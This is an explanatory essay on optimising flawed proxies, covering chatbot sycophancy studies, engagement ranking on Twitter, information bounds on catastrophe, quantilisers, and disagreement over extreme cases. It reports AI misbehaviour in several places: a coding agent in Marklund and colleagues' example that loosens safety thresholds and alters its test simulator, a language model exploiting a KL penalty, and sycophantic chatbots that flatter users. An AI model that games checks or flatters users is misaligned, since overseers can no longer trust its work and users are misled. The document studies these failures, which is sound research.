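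This apparent early gain and its later loss do not quite match the curve that optimising a proxy produces. Most of the tasks have no correct answer, so someone who moves away from a first inclination on how much to give a stranger has not necessarily made a better choice. More importantly, the experimenters increased the flattery by instruction and did not optimise for approval. Participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. A company that used those ratings as its proxy would therefore have had a small incentive to avoid the extra flattery.

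The benefit seems to come from information. People converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and raised more points against their leaning, and the more sycophantic version supplied fewer of both. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who know chatbots are sycophantic discount the praise but still use the facts. They found that frequent AI users converged more than others, which supports this explanation.

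That explanation would also account for a less favourable result. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), people tried to discover a rule while talking to an AI agent. The default behaviour of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. Someone with a wrong guess needs an example that contradicts it, and a chatbot that only offers confirmation doesn't provide one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on a problem-solving task with either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and the less sycophantic one corrected more of their mistaken beliefs.

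Politics may be another area where agreement does more harm. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants on four political topics. Chatbots built to be sycophantic made participants' attitudes more extreme and increased their overconfidence, but Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in those experiments.

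### Approval now and satisfaction later

A single conversation cannot show whether flattery does harm that builds up over time, the possibility OpenAI had in mind when it blamed short-term feedback. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth used no chatbot.

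After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and rated the conversation as more helpful. A company that looked only at these ratings would have considered the chatbot a clear success. Over the three weeks, however, its users were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with others. They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family.

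The harm is small, and the team preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The difference is relative to the neutral chatbot, so it shows that a plainer chatbot would have been better for people's social satisfaction, but it doesn't show whether having no chatbot would have been better. This is evidence that higher approval can accompany a worse outcome, but there is no starting level from which to judge net harm.

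Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles, unlabelled and in random order, and choose which one to continue with. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic chatbot; an even split would have been a third for each style. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

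This need not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that participants slightly disliked extra flattery. Their participants compared a sycophantic chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, and they were working on economic decisions, not personal troubles. People may well prefer some flattery to none but dislike too much of it. If so, optimising for approval would make a chatbot moderately sycophantic, but no more than that. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have reached this level. They sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found all of them sycophantic on average, with no upward trend since 2024.

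A moderate level of sycophancy can still be too high for some purposes, and users are unreliable at reporting it. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation. Rathje and colleagues concluded that people are partly blind to sycophancy. Users who mistake agreement for an impartial opinion will give both a thumbs-up.

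### Engagement ranking on Twitter

Social networks relied on a similar proxy, engagement, for years before chatbots became common. In 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for two minutes. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a chronological feed, so it did increase engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues investigated whether it also gave people what they said they wanted in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

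In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet, which they saw in random order and without knowing which feed it came from. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

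| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the engagement feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents (0.24 standard deviations each), and they left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents (−0.17). But readers also felt a little happier with the feed's tweets (+0.12).

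By the users' own account, engagement ranking improved the feed very slightly overall but made the political part worse than chronological order would have. The overall result resembles a shortfall, and the political result is net harm if stated preferences are the goal and the chronological feed is the starting point. The audit compares only feeds with engagement ranking on or off, with no weaker settings in between, so it cannot show whether the political feed improved before it got worse.

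The study also measured the ranking's effects at only one point in time. The ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and what they wrote over the years, so the chronological feed reflected some of its effects. The changes in how readers felt about their opponents may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation.

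An obvious alternative is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets that each participant had rated and keeping the ten that the participant most wanted to see, with ties broken at random. Compared with the engagement feed, the result was less angry, sad and anxious, and also less partisan and hostile. (Participants were bound to prefer this feed, since their preferences had selected it, so their preference is not separate evidence that it was good for them.)

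The feed based on stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because people had filtered out attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed. Stated preferences are therefore also a flawed proxy, because people ask for less disagreement as well as less anger, and a feed that provides both may reinforce what they already believe.

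Milli and colleagues removed much of this problem in the simulation with a small adjustment. When participants wanted two tweets equally, they gave priority to the one without hostility towards political opponents, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. The simulation had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. A real platform could choose from far more, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. But users seldom state these preferences, so the platform would have to predict most of them, and would then be optimising another proxy.

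## Limiting how hard the proxy is pushed

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update within days because people noticed the harm and the previous model still worked. A more capable system might do damage that nobody can reverse, which is a reason to limit in advance how hard it optimises its proxy. One formal argument for such a limit is that a safe objective for a very capable system would have to contain an impossible amount of information. Another is that a quantiliser, which is a way of choosing actions, caps expected harm even when the objective is flawed.

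### What counts as a catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how a system achieves them. With such an objective, a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but the system would then choose the method. In the paper's example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and for passing tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company could forbid either trick once it knew about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

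The paper defines catastrophe using two kinds of ignorance. The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average value of the goal that a system can achieve if its behaviour contains no information about its environment or human values. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best average value that results when a very capable system knows its environment thoroughly but optimises an objective unrelated to human values, such as an untrained reward model. Such a system might rearrange the world to fit an arbitrary pattern.

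Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be close to zero and V₀ to be far above it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† somewhere between the two. They think of V₀ as the designer's position before deploying any AI, so a catastrophe is a net harm, and the threshold determines how severe that harm must be. A malicious system could do even worse, but the paper is not about malice.

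*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund et al., 2026) later replaced both reference points. The upper one became the value of deploying no system, and the lower one became the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which every state of the world is equally likely at each moment. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves things slightly below the upper point, while a catastrophe undoes much of what human activity has achieved.

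### How much information a safe objective needs

The main theorem of the earlier paper gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the goal G that the proxy M must contain if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · [ V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)) ].

Here b, the baseline term, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the value of primordial outcomes. Each outcome has some chance that a capable system could bring it about, averaged over the environments the system might face, and the *attainability* p is the largest of these averages. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability V† and one that lands heads with probability b.

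A special case in the paper shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is either safe (G = 1) or unsafe (G = 0), and each is safe with probability b, independently of the others. (A randomly chosen policy leads to a safe outcome with probability greater than b, so acting at random is safer than optimising an arbitrary objective.) The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designer must fix the proxy before learning which group that is, and the system then picks the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score.

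If the proxy contains no information, that outcome is safe with probability b. Raising the probability to V† requires at least the number of bits in the square brackets for an average group. Because outcomes are independent, information about one group can't be used to infer anything about another, so the designer has to supply this many bits 1/p times. Marklund and colleagues compare the result to a contingency plan that has to include a safe alternative for every possible situation.

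Suppose that V† is 0.5, b is 0.01 and p is one in a million. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits, so the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, the size of a short novel in plain text. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so it would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, or about 28 million if a third of the choices were wrong. That is a lot for a research team but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A safe objective might need far more information than the theorem's minimum, but a minimum of this size does not rule one out.

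Marklund and colleagues arrive at a very different figure, which could be millions or billions of terabytes. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of the prompts, data and logs it will ever see, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

The lower end of that range uses the same attainability of one in a million, so the whole difference comes from the number of bits per group, which rises from 2.33 to several trillion. With a threshold of 0.5, one terabyte per group requires a baseline term of about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Even a baseline term of one in a trillion would give a total of only 19 million bits, or 2.4 megabytes. The estimate uses the number of bits needed to describe one complete record, but the theorem depends on the number needed to single out some safe record, which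 is much lower unless almost no records are safe.

Perhaps almost no possible outcomes are valuable. Nearly every possible terabyte of data is meaningless noise, and a system that optimised an arbitrary objective might well produce a world that looked like noise. But a designer could exclude most of that noise with a short rule. The theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, even when two records differ only by a millisecond in one log entry. If a description of k bits were enough to generate everything people value, k bits would also be enough for a perfect proxy, however many outcomes there were.

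### What happens when values generalise

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem for a simple kind of generalisation. They divide outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and values are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in the most attainable cell. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, so a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

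The result depends heavily on that extreme case. Suppose instead that each outcome in a cell has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. With a thousand outcomes per cell, about one cell in a thousand is attainable, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. With a million outcomes per cell, it falls below 4 bits. Real cases probably lie between the extreme case and full independence. A system that can keep a power grid running can do so in countless trivially different ways, and which of those details it can produce is largely a matter of chance.

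The second theorem also excludes any rule that applies across cells, such as "more blackouts are worse". Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Independence may better describe outcomes very unlike any that people have judged before, and strong optimisation tends to lead to such outcomes. But the theorem assumes, rather than shows, that familiar judgements are no guide to them.

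Another assumption is that what people value is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* gives reasons to doubt this. People have spent a long time improving their surroundings, and evolution has fitted human needs to conditions on Earth, such as plentiful oxygen. If good outcomes are unusually easy to reach, the designer has less to specify.

Finally, the minimum applies to an objective the designer fixes in advance. In the special case, a designer who could wait to learn which group was attainable would need information about that group alone, which would take a few bits instead of a few million. Marklund and colleagues therefore suggest updating the proxy as the system acts, but they do not establish when this would prevent a catastrophe.

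### Goldilocks' law

The same paper argues that an objective too crude for a very capable system can still be useful to a constrained one. Let P₀ be a random choice among the best uninformed policies. The constrained system chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · (expected proxy score) − KL(P from P₀).

At λ = 0 the system acts at random. As λ grows, the proxy has more influence and the system moves further from P₀, so λ measures optimisation pressure. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any information limit, however small, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ give an average goal value above V₀. They call this theorem *Goldilocks' law*. Its only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good their results are.

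The proof uses a proxy equal to ηG plus independent normal noise, with η small enough to meet the information limit. At λ = 0, the average value of the goal rises at a rate of η times the average variance of the goal among the starting policies. If half the starting policies achieve 1 and half achieve 0, the variance is 0.25, and with η = 0.1 the rate is 0.025 per unit of λ. Since the rate is positive, a small enough amount of pressure must help.

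The theorem does not identify the "just right" pressure that the law's name suggests. It shows that the value rises at the very start, but not how far it rises, where it peaks or whether it has only one peak. The information bound implies a later fall below the threshold, but only under that bound's assumptions. The law is also a claim about *some* proxy, one constructed so that its errors are independent of the goal. For proxies in general, the value initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and goal among the starting policies, which can be negative.

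In Wahi's five-output model, the right pressure depends heavily on the proxy. When the proxy overrates two rare outputs, average quality under this kind of optimisation peaks at a λ of about 6 and returns to its starting level at about 25. When the proxy overrates the most common output, the covariance is −0.03 and the best λ is zero. Restricting the means of optimisation is no more reliable. Wahi also considers a system that can only turn a single dial, much as a prompt can shift a model's style, and limits how far the dial can turn. The system's final quality is 0.60 under the first proxy and 0.04 under the second.

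*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows how to predict part of this curve. If training maximises a reward minus β times the new model's KL divergence from the original, the gain in reward at the optimum is exactly β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Engineers can estimate this gain from the original model's outputs before training. But when the reward is a proxy, the estimate predicts only the rise in the proxy score, and the same paper shows that errors in the proxy do more damage as β shrinks. Stopping rules based on the angle between proxy and goal or on the amount of comparison data give a stopping point, but each depends on a quantity that designers can at best estimate.

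### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's proposal, the *quantiliser*, limits the harm from a bad proxy without requiring knowledge of where the proxy goes wrong. Taylor was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and presented the idea at a conference in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

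The ceiling on harm takes two steps to derive. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Keeping only the top fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times likelier and rules out the rest, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

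The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times its level under the base distribution. If ordinary actions carry a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a quantiliser with q = 1% carries a risk of at most one in 10,000. The risk reaches that figure only if every disastrous action is in the top 1%.

No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. If a method made some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D, all the harm might lie in that action, and the guarantee would fail. Each action's probability therefore has to stay at or below D(a)/q, and the expected score is highest when the highest-scoring actions get as much probability as this limit allows.

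Best-of-100 sampling and a 1 per cent quantiliser can each make an output at most 100 times likelier than it is under the model they sample from. People who use best-of-n with a moderate n therefore already have a guarantee of this kind for each choice, provided that the model is safe. A limit on KL divergence protects much less well against rare disasters, since even a tight limit can let a very unlikely error become thousands of times likelier.

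*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that receives false rewards in some states. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold and stays there. If a hundred states qualify and one is corrupt, the agent has a 1% chance of settling in the corrupt one. A maximiser would always settle in the corrupt state if that state showed the highest reward.

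### Choosing the fraction

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in terms of the goal. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, so its error X is never negative, and X averages at most k under the base distribution. Then the quantiliser's average goal value is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

To see what this implies, let proxy scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, with k = 0.01.

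| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed goal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

The guarantee is best at about q = 0.14. By q = 0.02, it is no better than the guarantee for copying the base distribution. Actual results could be much better than these worst cases, but unlike Goldilocks' law, the calculation gives a specific level of pressure.

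It can do so only because k is known. Designers could try to measure k by checking a sample of ordinary actions, but an average error of 0.01 might come entirely from one action in a million with an error of 10,000. A check of 10,000 actions would miss such an action 99 per cent of the time. Designers would then need to estimate how often ordinary behaviour leads to disaster, and for unprecedented disasters there is no record on which to base an estimate.

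### Where the base distribution comes from

The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in a thousand actions drawn from it is disastrous, a 1 per cent quantiliser might cause a disaster one time in ten. A base of untrained, random policies is safe for the reason Marklund and colleagues give, but almost nothing in its top 1 per cent would be useful. Human behaviour is a better source of competent actions. According to MIRI, using it as the base would also make the quantiliser unlikely to hand its task to a more dangerous maximiser, as long as people rarely do so.

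In practice, a system would have to learn the human distribution from examples, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this is hazardous in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the people being imitated would never take a certain dangerous action. In a situation unlike any in its training data, a sensible imitator might still give the action a probability of one in a thousand, because the data do not rule it out. A 1 per cent quantiliser built on the imitator could then take the action one time in ten.

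Cohen and colleagues study agents that maximise reward while staying within a KL limit of an ideal Bayesian imitator. They prove that once something new happens, such an agent can pursue nearly maximal reward at a modest KL divergence from the imitator. This is because the imitator gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. If event E has not happened yet, the explanation "behave like these people until E happens, then maximise reward" fits the data exactly as well as "behave like these people". Its program is only slightly longer if the event and the reward are simple to describe, so the imitator gives it non-negligible weight.

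More training data helps very little. Simple events that have never happened become rarer as experience accumulates, but the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving car developers, who keep encountering road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

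They also trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the predictions of the openly available model Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral seldom gave simple behaviours a very low probability, so the penalty for them was small, and the trained model exploited this. The outcome was bad but not catastrophic, and it supports the argument about imitators more than the claim that near-maximal reward is dangerous. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is impossible to compute and nobody has tested an approximation.

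### Repeated decisions

The limit of 100 times the base risk applies to a single decision. If a system quantilises many decisions separately and the harms add up, the total is still at most 100 times the base total. But some harms result only from a combination of steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each with a base probability of one in a thousand. Ordinary behaviour would cause it one time in a billion. A 1 per cent quantiliser can raise the probability of each action to one in ten, which raises the probability of the disaster to one in a thousand, a million times the base risk.

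Repetition also makes the problem with imitators worse. If an imitator gives a dangerous course of action a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about one in 10³⁰, a single quantilised decision cannot make it a real threat, but sixteen decisions in a row can together multiply its probability by up to 10³², which is enough to make it likely.

The system could instead quantilise whole plans, choosing at random from the top 1 per cent of complete sequences. This restores the limit of 100 but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps with normally distributed scores. Quantilising each step separately raises the average score per step by 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for quantilising the whole plan.

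As a compromise, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* assumes that the hidden harm is a penalty added to the reward at each step. Finding the best policy for a long sequence of steps is then not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. But the guarantee does not cover harm from a combination of steps unless the description of the current state records that the combination has occurred.

### The value given up

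The limit applies to benefits as well as harms. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion tries, a 1 per cent quantiliser will choose it at most once in ten million. It can reliably match people's better work, but it will hardly ever produce the discoveries people would want a superhuman system for. Lowering q makes such discoveries more likely, but it raises the limit on harm in the same proportion.

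Quantilising can also remove hidden benefits. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of good and half do 1,000 units of harm, and the proxy measures neither. The average error is zero, so the base distribution looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher on the proxy, the quantiliser keeps the harm and discards the good that offset it. Carey shows that if the proxy can underrate and overrate actions without limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If the proxy can overrate actions only up to a limit but underrate them without limit, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than any degree of quantilising in between.

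*When to use quantilization* treats unlimited error in both directions as the realistic assumption for a fully autonomous system with a broad task, because its actions could have vast consequences either way. A quantiliser suits narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a human is enough and people have conveyed everything important through either the proxy or their example.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simple control tasks and games, with 380 to 3,835 recorded human attempts at each as the base. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. A system trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. In all three tasks, quantilisers achieved more of the goal than maximisers did.

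Quantilisers compared less favourably with plain imitation. On the hopping task, where they have no theoretical guarantee, a quantiliser imitating the top 1 per cent of attempts clearly beat imitation of all attempts. On the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game in which the proxy could overrate play but not underrate it, as the guarantee requires. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantiliser, whereas these systems learned an approximation from a sample of human play. According to a contributor to Forethought's newsletter, how to train a large system as a quantiliser is an open problem.

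## Why people who agree on ordinary cases disagree on extreme ones

Limiting how hard a proxy is optimised protects a goal that has a definite value for every outcome, even if nobody can compute that value. The models and experiments so far have included such a goal, often a true reward or the score of a gold reward model. There may be no such goal for happiness or morality. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) argues that people can agree on almost every ordinary use of a word yet have no common meaning to apply in extreme cases.

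### Happiness rankings that change with the question

Alexander starts from surveys in which the happiest countries depend on the question asked. The source seems to be Scientific American's *Finland Is the Happiest Country in the World, and Finns Aren't Happy about It*, in which a Finnish researcher compares four measures of happiness. In the best known, people rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible).

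More recent figures are available for each measure. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) ranks 147 countries by their life ratings for 2023–2025. *Report Shows Emotional Distress Rising Worldwide* (Newsreel Asia) gives Gallup's figures for daily enjoyment, and *Trends in Prevalent Cases and Disability-Adjusted Life-Years of Depressive Disorders Worldwide* covers depression in 2021. *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports on meaning in 22 countries.

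| Measure | Best places according to Alexander | More recent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one's life | Scandinavia | Finland 1st, Iceland 2nd, Denmark 3rd, Costa Rica 4th |
| Positive emotion | Latin America | Enjoyment: Denmark 93%, Paraguay 92%, Indonesia 91%, Mexico 90% |
| Little depression | Australia | Lowest rates in Brunei, Singapore, Tonga, Samoa and Myanmar |
| Meaning in life | Africa | Sweden 19th of 22, though 2nd for life ratings |

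The rankings for life ratings and positive emotion still differ, but they now overlap more at the top. When Sherwood News compared earlier rankings, no country was in the top ten for both. Costa Rica came closest, at 12th for life ratings and 7th for emotions. It has since risen to 4th for life ratings, up from 23rd in 2023, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Denmark does very well on both life ratings and enjoyment, but Paraguay and Indonesia are only 57th and 87th for life ratings. Indonesia does lead a separate happiness survey by the polling company Ipsos, according to Aaj News' *World's happiest country?*. The claim about Australia has the least support, since the Scientific American article does not mention Australia, and Australia is not among the five countries with the lowest rates of depression.

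Oishi and Diener (2014), in *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life*, compared 132 nations and found that life satisfaction was higher in rich nations, while meaning in life was higher in poor ones. Togo and Senegal were among the highest for meaning, but they rank 131st and 107th in the latest life ratings. This is a wider gap than in the ellipse Gregory Lewis used to explain why extremes diverge, where the leader on one measure is still close to the top on the other. Togo and Senegal are closer to the bottom on life ratings.

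### A word learned from examples

Alexander does not conclude that happiness is meaningless. Nearly everyone would agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Words like "happy" and "strong" summarise many properties that usually go together. We can say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than an 80-year-old woman without comparing their grips, arms and legs separately. The summary becomes a problem only when we compare Tyson with another very strong man, who may have a better grip but weaker arms.

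Alexander thinks that people have never settled how much weight each part of happiness has, so they can't work out the answer in hard cases by averaging the parts. A child learns to use the word correctly from many examples, such as a happy millionaire and a sad prisoner. But the millionaire does well on every measure of happiness and the prisoner does badly on all of them, so the child can't tell from such examples whether happiness means satisfaction with life or frequent good feelings. If someone then describes a satisfied but unemotional Finn and a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, the child will still have an opinion about which of them is happier. Alexander suspects that this opinion depends on accidents of how the child learned the word.

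Measuring the parts more carefully may not help, because each part also combines several things. Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* describes an index of positive experiences that averages answers about rest, respect, laughter, learning and enjoyment. Helliwell and colleagues use the same poll but average only the last three.

### Two judges

Suppose that two judges, Anna and Ben, rate people's happiness by their life satisfaction and positive emotion. Anna gives satisfaction 70 per cent of the weight and emotion 30 per cent, and Ben does the reverse. Both attributes are normally distributed, and we rescale each to have a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, the correlation between Anna's and Ben's ratings is

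ρ = (0.42 + 0.58r) / (0.58 + 0.42r),

and they disagree about which of two randomly chosen people is happier with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

| Correlation between satisfaction and emotion | Correlation between the judges' ratings | Pairs on which the judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 0 | 0.72 | 24% |
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 39% |
| −1 | −1 | 100% |

If satisfaction and cheerfulness have a correlation of 0.9, Anna and Ben could talk for a long time without noticing that they mean different things by "happy". They can disagree about which of two people is happier only if one is more satisfied and the other more cheerful, which is true of 14 per cent of pairs. Even then, they agree if one person's lead is more than 2.3 times as large as the other's.

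Alexander imagines two people who agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness. If the questions compared random pairs at this correlation, Anna's and Ben's weights would have to be almost equal, at about 50.3 and 49.7 per cent. But people are more likely to ask about obvious contrasts, such as Costa Rica and North Korea, than random pairs, so two people with quite different weights might agree nearly all the time.

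The judges disagree more often at the top, on about a fifth of pairs among the people in Anna's top 1 per cent. The disagreement is still mild, because the person Anna rates highest out of 1,000 averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean by her standard and 3.19 by Ben's.

In the last row of the table, every gain in satisfaction comes with an equal loss of positive emotion, so Anna always prefers the more satisfied person and Ben always prefers the more cheerful one. Their weights are the same as in the first row, so the difference between the rows comes entirely from the cases they judge.

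Organisations that rank countries have the same problem. According to the World Happiness Report, indexes that combine several dimensions of well-being differ because each team chooses variables and weights that reflect its own interests. The report avoids choosing weights by asking people to rate their lives as a whole, so each respondent has to choose them instead. VanderWeele cites research suggesting that people answering this question often think of money and status rather than relationships.

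### Do the parts of happiness go together?

The argument works only if the parts of happiness are positively correlated in ordinary life. *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* denies this for meaning and positive emotion. It claims that the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity, so every gain in meaning brings an equal loss of good feeling. Its examples are a chief executive who finds the job both crushing and inspiring, and veterans who both hated and loved war.

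The correlation between meaning and positive emotion cannot be perfectly negative, because then nobody could have more of both than someone else, as the millionaire surely does compared with the prisoner. The author later doubts the claim too, admitting that other examples suggest no trade-off and that nobody can survey every way of living. Someone who picks striking cases can make the relation look positive, negative or absent.

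Survey evidence is a better guide, though it mostly concerns life satisfaction rather than positive emotion. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, Oishi says that Americans who are more satisfied with life also tend to find it more meaningful. Comparisons between nations show a different pattern. *Financial Resources, Meaning and Happiness* (2022) treats meaning as a source of happiness that people with less money rely on more because they can't afford many of the others.

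The correlation therefore depends on whom we compare. Someone who learned the word "happy" by comparing neighbours would have seen satisfaction and meaning rise together, and would have had no reason to decide which one the word meant. Someone comparing Sweden with Togo has to decide. The national rankings support Alexander's claim that examples don't settle a concept's content, but since neither country is a strange or extreme case, they also show that a concept can become ambiguous in ordinary cases.

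### Moral theories and the transit map

Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians think people should produce as much well-being as possible, deontologists think they should follow moral rules, and those who hold a religious morality think they should obey God. All three groups approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. A moral theory is plausible partly because it gives the expected answers in cases like these, so every theory that people take seriously will more or less agree on them.

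The theories recommend different things when people follow them to their limits. In Alexander's deliberately absurd examples, utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, religious believers would spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and deontologists would all have to become libertarians. Alexander calls the range of familiar cases Mediocristan and the range of extreme ones Extremistan, borrowing both terms from the writer Nassim Taleb.

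Alexander then begins to doubt the comparison with grip and arm strength. People with the strongest grips also have fairly strong arms, just as Ben thinks highly of the person Anna rates happiest. But from a religious point of view, a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue would be an abomination rather than the second-best outcome. Alexander suggests replacing the ellipse with a San Francisco Bay Area train map. The Red and Green Lines run together from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take either. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

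The two pictures differ in how much we can learn from ordinary cases. If the ellipse fits, we can measure the correlation among ordinary cases and use it to predict how far the extremes will diverge. If the shared track fits, the two lines coincide in ordinary cases, so we can't use those cases to predict where either line ends. Moral theories could be like the shared track if they agree only because of the circumstances of ordinary life. Feeding a hungry neighbour, for example, relieves suffering, respects a duty and obeys a religious command all at once. Someone with unlimited power could pursue one of these aims at the expense of the others.

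Anna and Ben can illustrate the change. Suppose that ordinary people have 4 units each of satisfaction and positive emotion, and that the two can never add up to more than 10. Any improvement in both pleases both judges. If Anna could design a life without restriction, however, she would choose 10 units of satisfaction and no positive emotion. She would give that life a score of 7, while Ben would give it 3, less than the 4 he gives an ordinary life. (Both judges value every unit equally. With diminishing returns, their choices would be less extreme.)

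*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that nobody has data for such diagrams, and draws an arbitrary alternative that it says makes no less sense than the original. The objection is fair to the ellipse, which implies a correlation that no one has measured. But the transit map requires only that the theories agree on familiar cases and give opposed answers to some unfamiliar ones, which we can check by applying them.

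### Conflict within one person

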